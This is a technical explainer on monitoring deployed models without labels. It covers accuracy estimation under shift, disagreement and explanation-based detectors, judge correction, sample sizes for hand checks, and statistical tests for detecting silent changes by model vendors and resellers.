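*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents PAPE, a method meant to correct a model's calibration for the particular shift that has occurred. PAPE trains a classifier to tell reference cases from live ones, then gives more weight to reference cases that look more like the live data. If the two samples are the same size, a reference case that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being live counts three times as much as one it gives 50%. PAPE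 then recalibrates the model's probabilities on the weighted reference cases and averages them over the live data.

They also prove that if the average calibration error on the live data is at most α, the accuracy estimate is wrong by at most α. The bound is useful, but measuring the calibration error on live data requires labels.

An early version of the paper tested the method on more than 600 combinations of a US census dataset and a model, in batches of 2,000 cases. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.4 percentage points. The new method reduced this to about 0.8 and NannyML's standard estimator to 0.9. Average thresholded confidence, which had done so well on photographs, barely reduced it, to almost 1.4. Kivimäki and colleagues likewise found that the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

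The new method caught 68% of large changes in accuracy, and 63% of its alarms were correct. Most of the researchers work for NannyML, which could bias the results, but the results are modest. The test was also fairly easy, because census data drift slowly from year to year. All of these estimators need the model's probabilities, which some hosted services don't return.

### Estimates from disagreement between models

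Disagreement between models can reveal errors without using probabilities. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 letters to a second vendor's model and the two models differ on 120. Together they have made at least 120 errors, so at least one model has made 60 or more, which means its accuracy on these letters is 94% or less.

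Agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right, because both can make the same mistake. For example, both would probably put the stolen bicycle under travel. Estimating accuracy from disagreement therefore requires an assumption about how often the models are both wrong on the same input.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement between classifiers with logical rules, such as that an animal can't be both a bird and a fish. When the classifiers' predictions together broke a rule, at least one classifier had to be wrong. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. A later method trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses how often they disagree as its estimate of the error rate. When Garg and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews, its estimates were off by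 17.9 percentage points on average.

#### How D3M works

D3M checks for disagreement among answers that one model could plausibly have given. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (NeurIPS 2025) describes its three stages.

The developer trains the model on labelled data, using a last layer that gives each class a bell curve of possible logits instead of a single logit. The curve is wider where the training data leave more doubt. The model's usual answer, ȳ, is the class with the highest average probability.

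**Calibration.** The developer draws a batch of m inputs from held-out data known to come from the training distribution. For each input, the software draws 5,000 alternative answers from the bell curves. It then computes how often the k-th set of alternatives differs from the usual answers:

DisRate(k) = (1/m) Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

The term in the sum is 1 if the alternative answer to input i differs from the usual one, and 0 otherwise. The software keeps the largest of the 5,000 rates. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which shows how large the maximum gets when nothing has shifted.

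**Deployment.** The software computes the same maximum for a batch of live inputs. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if this maximum reaches the level that 90% of the calibration batches stayed below. If that level is 0.20 and one set of alternatives differs from the usual answers on 13 of 50 live inputs, that rate of 0.26 triggers the alarm.

D3M takes the maximum because a harmful shift should allow some model to fit the training data well but give different answers on the new data. In practice, D3M is closer to the confidence methods than this suggests, because the software draws the alternative answers separately for each input, according to the model's own probabilities. At the standard setting, the expected disagreement therefore equals one minus the model's average confidence, so D3M is likely to miss mistakes that the model makes confidently.

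#### Results on three public datasets

The public tests used shifts that were known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs chosen to match CIFAR-10 closely, but many models do slightly worse on it. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. The table shows the share of batches in which D3M detected the shift.

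| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With batches of 50 inputs, a classifier two-sample test detected 98% of the shifted heart disease batches but only 4% of those from CIFAR-10.1, whose images look almost the same as the training images. D3M's detection rate varied less between the two datasets. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better than D3M on both at that batch size, detecting 82% and 83%, but it needs the training data during monitoring and must fine-tune models on each new batch.

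D3M's results probably overstate its performance. The researchers chose settings partly by how well they detected the shift being tested, and they counted only runs whose false alarm rate was below 10%. A hospital can check the false alarm rate in advance, but it can't tune a monitor to a shift that hasn't happened yet. The results also varied a lot between runs. For heart disease with 50 inputs, the average was 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33.

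#### Results on hospital records

The hospital data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the tests used batches of 200 patients. D3M raised fewer false alarms than ordinary shift detectors on the later records, where performance hardly fell. The harmful shift, in patients' ages, was extreme. In the training data, 0.8% of the younger patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the patients over 85 whom the researchers mixed in. Every method detected this shift, so the hospital tests support D3M mainly as a way to avoid false alarms.

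#### What the theory assumes

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't cover the new bicycle rule. It also assumes a good model. If plausible alternative models already disagree widely on familiar data, extra disagreement on new data may not stand out, and more live data won't help.

The paper proves that when accuracy falls, some plausible model, the one that gives the right answers, will disagree more with the deployed model. Its proof of the converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, has a gap. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Disagreement is itself an event, so its rate can't rise by more than that distance. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a D3M alarm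 indicates harm, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

#### Which steps a deployer can carry out

| Step | What it takes | Who can do it for a vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Labelled training data and the special last layer | The vendor |
| Calibration | The trained model and an unlabelled in-distribution sample | The vendor, or a deployer to whom the vendor gives both |
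| Monitoring | The trained model, live inputs and the alarm level | The vendor, or a deployer with the weights |

A deployer of a hosted language model can't do any of this alone. If the vendor supplied the weights with the special last layer but no sample, the deployer could calibrate on its own January traffic. An alarm would then mean that disagreement was higher than in January. The insurer could also train its own small classifier on checked letters and apply D3M to it, but that classifier may fail on different letters than the vendor's model does.

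### Monitoring changes in explanations

Another approach looks at how a model uses its inputs. Shapley values divide a prediction among the input's features, such as a car's age and mileage. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a model that adds up independent features, the value of feature j is

Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's weight in the model and μⱼ its average. If each year of a car's age adds £50 to the predicted repair cost and the average car is six years old, a ten-year-old car gets a value of £200 for age. If paint colour has a weight of 0, its value is always 0, so a change in fashionable colours causes no alarm.

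*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes these values for an in-distribution sample and for new data, then runs a classifier two-sample test on the two sets. If the classifier can tell them apart, its weights show which features' influence has changed.

In one simulation, two features kept their individual distributions but became slightly correlated, and the model's prediction depended on their product. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature did not detect the change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷, though with 50,000 samples even a small change would produce a very low p-value.

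A change in explanations isn't necessarily harmful. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is the sum of two features and the model has learned to add them. One feature starts between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and then they swap ranges. The explanations change completely, but the model still adds the features and is as accurate as before. A harmful shift can also leave the explanations unchanged. When the insurer changes its bicycle rule, the letters and the model stay the same, so the explanations do too.

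The method was designed for tables of data. It needs a reference sample and either the model itself or a great many calls to it. This is because an exact Shapley value compares predictions with and without a feature for every combination of the others. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, although software can approximate the result. For a hosted language model, the insurer would have to send each letter many times with different words removed.

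*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide an estimated change in performance among the features, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know. The method carries labels over from old cases to new ones, so its estimate is accurate only if the shift roughly preserves the labels. The thesis by Mougan Navarro trains a second model to predict the first one's uncertainty, then explains the second model. Once there is other evidence of a problem, both methods can help an engineer find its cause.

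### Model judges for generated text

Suppose the insurer also uses a language model to write replies to customers. Two replies can differ in every sentence and both be good, so disagreement alone no longer indicates an error. Many developers instead ask another language model to judge the replies. Seegmiller and Preum, for instance, used GPT-4o to compare answers from mismatched and matched models.

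A judge can substitute for labels only if it recognises bad answers. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) provides indirect evidence on this, since it tests trained estimators rather than a language model prompted for a verdict. The estimators predict whether a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, has answered correctly. On Qwen3-14B's answers in high-stakes subjects, an estimator based on the text encoder Ettin and one based on a graph network had almost the same average AUROC, 0.65 and 0.64. But the Ettin estimator identified only 6% of the wrong answers, while the graph network estimator identified 68%.

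The difference matters a great deal to a monitor. If a judge approves a share s of good answers and rejects a share t of bad ones, and the true accuracy is a, its approval rate is

r = s·a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

If a judge approves 95% of good answers and rejects 6% of bad ones, a fall in the model's accuracy from 90% to 85% lowers the judge's approval rate only from 94.9% to 94.85%, which nobody would notice. If the judge rejected 70% of bad answers instead, the same fall would lower its approval rate from 88.5% to 85.25%.

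The insurer can solve the formula for a and so correct for the judge's errors:

a = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With r = 0.8525, s = 0.95 and t = 0.70, this gives 0.85, the true accuracy. But measuring s and t takes labelled answers, and a shift can change both. For example, a judge whose training data predate a new law may approve the monitored model's outdated replies. Averaging a judge's stated probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The Ettin estimator had a calibration error of about 0.18, so its accuracy estimate could be wrong by roughly 18 points under the bound that Białek and colleagues proved.

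### How many answers to check by hand

Clerks who check a random sample of answers need no assumption about the kind of shift. If they find a share p̂ of n answers correct, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The monitoring tool *Monitizer* (2024) uses the same formula to show the margin of error for a measured rate. For a measured accuracy of 90% on 200 letters, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin requires four times as many letters.

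Detecting a fall in accuracy is harder than estimating its level. Suppose accuracy used to be exactly 90% and the insurer uses a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The next table shows how many letters the clerks have to check for an 80% chance of detecting a fall.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Letters to check |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,860 |
| 85% | about 315 |
| 80% | about 85 |

Checking 315 letters at two minutes each takes a little over ten hours. But the insurer doesn't know its old accuracy exactly. If it estimates it from a sample of the same size, it needs about 690 letters from each period to detect a fall to 85%. This is a good reason to check a large sample at launch, since every later comparison can reuse it.

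Regular small checks are slow to detect moderate falls in accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues describe control charts, which were developed to monitor factory production. A typical chart raises an alarm when the number of faults is three standard deviations above normal. If clerks check 100 letters a week and normally find 10 errors, the standard deviation is 3, so the alarm goes off at around 20 errors. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the alarm goes off in only about one week in ten. Adding up the errors over several weeks, as CUSUM does, would find the fall sooner.

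The sample has to be random. If clerks check only the letters customers complain about, or those with low-confidence predictions, they will find a higher error rate than in the post as a whole. Such checks are useful for finding particular problems, but the insurer should keep their results out of the accuracy figure or weight them by how common such letters are. Clerks also have to apply the current rules, because labels based on last year's bicycle rule would hide the change the check is meant to find.

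### Combining a few labels with many model judgements

A judge can assess every letter but may be biased, while clerks can assess only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. Let c be 1 if a clerk finds an answer right and 0 if not, and let ĉ be the judge's verdict on the same answer. The estimate of accuracy is

average ĉ over the N unchecked letters + average (c − ĉ) over the n checked letters

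The second average measures the judge's bias and removes it. Suppose that clerks check 200 of a week's 7,000 letters, chosen at random, and that the judge assesses all of them:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk finds the answer right | 176 | 4 |
| Clerk finds the answer wrong | 6 | 14 |

The judge approves 91% of these answers but 90% are right, so the correction is −1 percentage point. If the judge approves 92% of the other 6,800 answers, the combined estimate is 91%.

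The margin of error is about

1.96 √(Var(ĉ) / N + Var(c − ĉ) / n)

where Var is the variance. N is so large that the first term hardly matters. The second is small if the judge usually agrees with the clerks. Here the margin is 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the clerks' labels alone. To get a margin of 3.2 points without the judge, the clerks would have to check almost 350 letters.

A bad judge can widen the margin. If it approved 95% of answers whether or not they were right, the margin would be about 5.1 points. A refinement multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number λ in both averages and chooses λ to minimise the margin. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the clerks' labels, so a useless judge barely widens the margin. In the example above, the best λ is about 0.72 and the margin falls to 3.0 points. The paper *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* applies the approach to monitoring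 for harmful shift.

This method can detect the change that the label-free methods miss. Suppose bicycles stolen on holiday make up 5% of the letters, and neither the model nor the judge knows about the new rule. The judge's approval rate stays at 92%, but about 10 of the 200 checked letters will concern such bicycles, and the clerks will now mark those answers wrong. The correction goes from −1 to −6 points, and the estimated accuracy falls from 91% to 86%. The judge now agrees with the clerks less often, which widens the margin to about 4.4 points. One week's sample may therefore not be enough to prove that accuracy has fallen, but the clerks would still see from the ten letters what had gone wrong.

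## Detecting that the vendor has changed the model

When the model starts to put more letters under "travel", either the letters or the model may have changed. A vendor can change a lot without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the vendor adds to every request), safety filters, and the rules that route requests between models. The name may also be an alias, which the vendor points at a newer version from time to time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Some vendors let a deployer request a dated version instead, but the software around that version can still change.

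Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing its most probable tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and nobody found the bug for weeks.

### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed list of inputs that a deployer sends to the model repeatedly. The insurer could pick 200 letters from January and send them every morning with the same instructions and settings. Because the letters stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the vendor, unless someone at the insurer has edited the instructions.

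The answers will vary a little even if the vendor changes nothing. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. But computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs.

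Short answers vary less than long ones. If about two of the insurer's 200 probe letters (1%) get an unusual category on an ordinary morning, and the letters vary independently, eight or more would get one by chance on only about one morning in 1,000.

A letter that is hard for the model to classify is more likely to reveal a small change in the model than a letter that is obviously about a car crash. The probe set should cover every category, and the insurer should add new kinds of letter as they arrive. If a new version of the model handles letters about pets differently and the set contains none, the probe answers will stay the same.

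### Reading the probes and the live letters together

The insurer can combine the probe set with a test for drift in its live letters. That test has to measure properties of the letters themselves, such as their length or their embeddings from an encoder that the insurer controls, because a test on the model's answers would react to changes in either the letters or the model.

| | Live letters as before | Live letters have changed |
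|---|---|---|
| **Probe answers as before** | Neither test shows a change. If clerks still find more errors, the right answers may have changed, as with the rule on stolen bicycles. | The letters have changed but the model probably has not, as after a storm. Clerks should check whether the model copes with the new letters. |
| **Probe answers have changed** | The vendor has probably changed the model or its software. Clerks should measure accuracy again, and the insurer should replace any baseline made from the model's answers. | Both have changed. The insurer can send January's letters again to estimate how much of the change in the answers comes from the model. |

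"As before" only means that a test raised no alarm, so a small change could still be present.

The bottom right cell is the hardest to interpret. Say the model put 20% of January's letters under travel and now puts 26% of June's letters there. The insurer sends all of January's letters to the current model, which puts 23% of them under travel. Measured on January's letters, the change of model therefore accounts for three points of the six-point rise, and the change in the letters accounts for the other three. Sending June's letters to the old model might give a different split, because the two models may differ more on some kinds of letter than on others. The insurer can check this only if the vendor still offers the old version.

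### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known comparison of this kind also shows how a badly chosen probe set can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. In the first version of the study, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

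But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a further test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. This suggests that both versions were bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

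The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The two tests probably gave different results for the March version because they used different composites. The essay's test left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and many are even. The March version could apparently recognize composites with a small factor but not the harder ones.

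The June version had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply was about four characters long, compared with 638 in March. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved in the opposite direction, rising from 49.6% to 76.2%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study found a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) rather than in capability (what it can do with the right prompt). In the coding task, for example, the June version added text around its code. The study counted this as a failure because the reply would no longer run as written, but did not check whether the code itself was correct. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had got worse, but it matters less to a deployer. If the insurer's software expects the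 single word "travel" and the model begins to reply with a sentence, the software may fail even though the model has chosen the right category. The essay acknowledges that such changes can break products.

OpenAI had labelled the two versions with their dates, so the study did not have to detect a silent change. A deployer without such labels has to decide whether the differences between two sets of answers are larger than chance would produce.

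### Model Equality Testing

That decision is harder for free text than for categories, because a model that writes replies to customers seldom produces the same reply twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solve this with a two-sample test:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue, but the insurer could use its letters.
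2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference and ten from the service under test. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Use these similarities as the kernel for maximum mean discrepancy, and compute a p-value.

The kernel in step 3 is

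k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

where yᵢ is the token at position i and the term is 1 if the two tokens match. "The claim concerns a roof" and "The claim involves a roof" match at four of five words. The kernel is crude, because adding one word near the start shifts all the later ones. "The new claim concerns a roof" matches the first sentence only at "The". But the test needs only a difference in averages. If answers from the two sources match each other less often than answers from the same source do, the sources probably differ.

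Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. The alterations included watermarking, which leaves a statistical trace in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computation. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test also had more than 50% power to detect light fine-tuning, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and probed with Wikipedia passages. This is encouraging for the insurer, whose probes may detect an update aimed at something else.

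In the summer of 2024, Liang and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though no provider received the results before publication.

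A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two endpoints can also be far apart because they fail in different ways.

If the weights are public, the deployer can run a stricter check by comparing the provider's output with that of its own copy of the model. When both use the same random seed, over 98% of the tokens match if the provider is honest, and Karvonen and colleagues could detect heavy quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Nobody outside the vendor can do this for a closed model, so the deployer would have to compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

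### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token reveals only which option the model picked, while log probabilities also show how close the other options were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to make a very cheap test:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most probable tokens. Services typically return between 5 and 20 of them.
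2. Repeat the request N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

5. Compute a p-value for S with a permutation test, which shuffles the replies between the two periods.

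Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i in the two periods. For instance, three tokens might average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 last week and −0.56, −1.48 and −2.99 this week. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, so S is 0.09.

The permutation test is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next even when the model hasn't changed. The letter "x" works as a prompt even though it has nothing to do with insurance, because fine-tuning or quantisation typically changes all of a model's weights and so shifts its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

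#### The benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They then measured how well three methods could distinguish the altered models from the originals. Two of the methods were Model Equality Testing and a comparison of accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

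| Method | AUROC | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer per prompt each hour, so collecting the ten answers per prompt used in each test would take ten hours. The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, where the 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap. But log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected removal only at about 6% and Model Equality Testing only at half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

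#### The field study

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared each run of 24 replies with the next. Under a stricter rule than in the benchmark, they raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Monitoring turned up 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 32. Published weights don't guarantee a stable service, because the company that runs them can still change the numerical precision or the software.

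The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed changes to compare with, the field study can't show how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes the strict rule missed.

The method also requires log probabilities, which only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive. A dishonest provider could also recognise the lone "x" and keep sending it to the old model.

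An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. The insurer might see an equally clear alarm whether the vendor has replaced its graphics cards or a new model has started to misfile home claims.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of the answer. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied.

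To see why these are so sensitive, consider two tokens whose logits differ by Δ. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

If the tokens are tied, Δ is 0 and P is 0.5. If a small update then raises Δ to 0.01, P rises only to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, and it would take hundreds of thousands of answers to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, P rises to 0.99995, so the model goes from picking each token half the time to almost always picking the first. For an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite, the same update would have no visible effect at that temperature.

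B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. For each later check, it collects three more answers per input and measures how far the share of each answer is from its share in the reference.

If a border input gave "A" 26 times and "B" 24 times in the reference, three new answers will all be the same by chance about a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks, so five unanimous results strongly suggest a change.

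In an extended version of the earlier benchmark, with nine models, B3IT had an AUROC of about 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this hid the first output token.

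The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so after such a change the deployer has to search for new ones.

### From an alarm to its consequences

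A deployer may prefer probes that keep working after the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every model. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, embeds the answers, and tests whether answers from different times are further apart than answers from the same time. It adds up the evidence over successive checks, so it can catch small changes without raising a false alarm every few weeks. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model, a new version, quantisation and different serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

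In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model served by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, but the model's weights may well have stayed the same. Another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025. When an endpoint is that unstable, an alarm is weak evidence that anything new has happened.

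Simpler measures can at least describe how generated text has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. The insurer could use this method to notice that replies to customers have become colder, which a distance between embeddings would not show.

To find out whether a change has made the model worse, the insurer needs correct answers for its probe letters. Suppose the old model sorted 192 of the 200 correctly. The new one gets 14 of those wrong but corrects 3 of the old mistakes, so it sorts 181 correctly. If the two models were equally good, the 17 letters that only one of them sorted correctly would split 14 to 3 or worse, in either direction, only about once in 80 times by chance. Clerks have to label the letters only once, unless the rules change.

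It makes sense for the insurer to run a cheap test, such as log-probability tracking or B3IT, every hour, and to run the labelled letters whenever that test raises an alarm. Even without an alarm, it should run the labelled letters every week or so, because a change might affect how the model handles long insurance letters without altering the first token of its reply to an "x".

### Services that resell access to models

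Some deployers buy access through a reseller, also called a relay, which passes requests on to the vendor. The reseller might secretly use a cheaper model for all requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls substitution, or for only some, which it calls dilution. Comparing the reseller's current answers with its past ones would miss a substitution that began on the first day. *KBF* (2026) adds that resellers change their suppliers and settings so often that past answers make a poor reference. An auditor therefore needs fresh or stored answers from the vendor's official service.

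Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a simple test that asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models have different favourites even when the choice should be random. The auditor asks each of five such questions 50 times, compares the shares of the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official service, and gets a p-value pⱼ for each question from a chi-squared test. The test then averages a transformed version of the five p-values:

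T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ))

The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. This formula gives great weight to any single question that shows a clear difference, even when the other questions show none. For example, if four questions each have a p-value of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But a failed audit doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, because the reseller's settings also affect the result. Every audit failed when the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but added a persona or a long piece of neutral text to the request. A reseller could also evade the test by recognising its odd questions and sending only those to the real model.

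Honest providers serve the same model in different ways, and allowing for this makes a test weaker. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two rival tests, once adjusted to accept legitimate settings, had no power to detect a 10% dilution with 200 requests. The insurer would also struggle to detect dilution with its probe letters. If a reseller sends 10% of requests to a model that sorts 5% of letters differently, only about one of the 200 probe answers will change. Accidental faults can also affect only a fraction of requests. The serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

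In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones often miss. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed from the official service's, compared with two of the other ten. The sample was small and not random, and a difference between the two groups at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

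Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have been adding hidden instructions or overstating the counts. A deployer can watch for this at no extra cost by recording the reported token count for each probe, which should stay the same from day to day.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven combinations gained or lost a flag. They collected new official answers for each round so that an update by the vendor would not look like a change by the reseller. An insurer that buys through a reseller could likewise send its probe letters to both the reseller and the vendor on the same morning. If the answers change at both, the vendor has probably updated the model. If they change only at the reseller, the insurer should ask the reseller why.

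## What vendors disclose about their training data

A deployer needs most of the methods described so far only because it lacks information that its vendor has. The vendor could fill this gap without sharing the whole training dataset. Even a small file of averages from that dataset would help the deployer measure how much its traffic differs from the training data, which it can't learn from its own past traffic.

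### What a monitor could use

The table lists seven things that a vendor could provide, roughly from most to least informative.

| Disclosure | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the training data | Test live data for mismatch with any two-sample test, and search for similar texts |
| A held-out in-distribution sample | Run the same tests, and set alarm levels for confidence scores or (with a suitable model) D3M |
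| Summary statistics of embeddings | Compute a Mahalanobis distance for each input and a Fréchet distance for each batch |
| A detector shipped with the model | Score each input for unfamiliarity |
| Composition by language and domain | Compare shares with the population stability index or the chi-squared test |
| Collection dates | Pick out inputs that depend on later facts |
| Known gaps | Flag inputs of the kinds that the vendor left out |

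A held-out sample is better than training examples for setting alarm levels because it comes from the training distribution but the model has not trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so an alarm level based on those examples would flag too many ordinary inputs.

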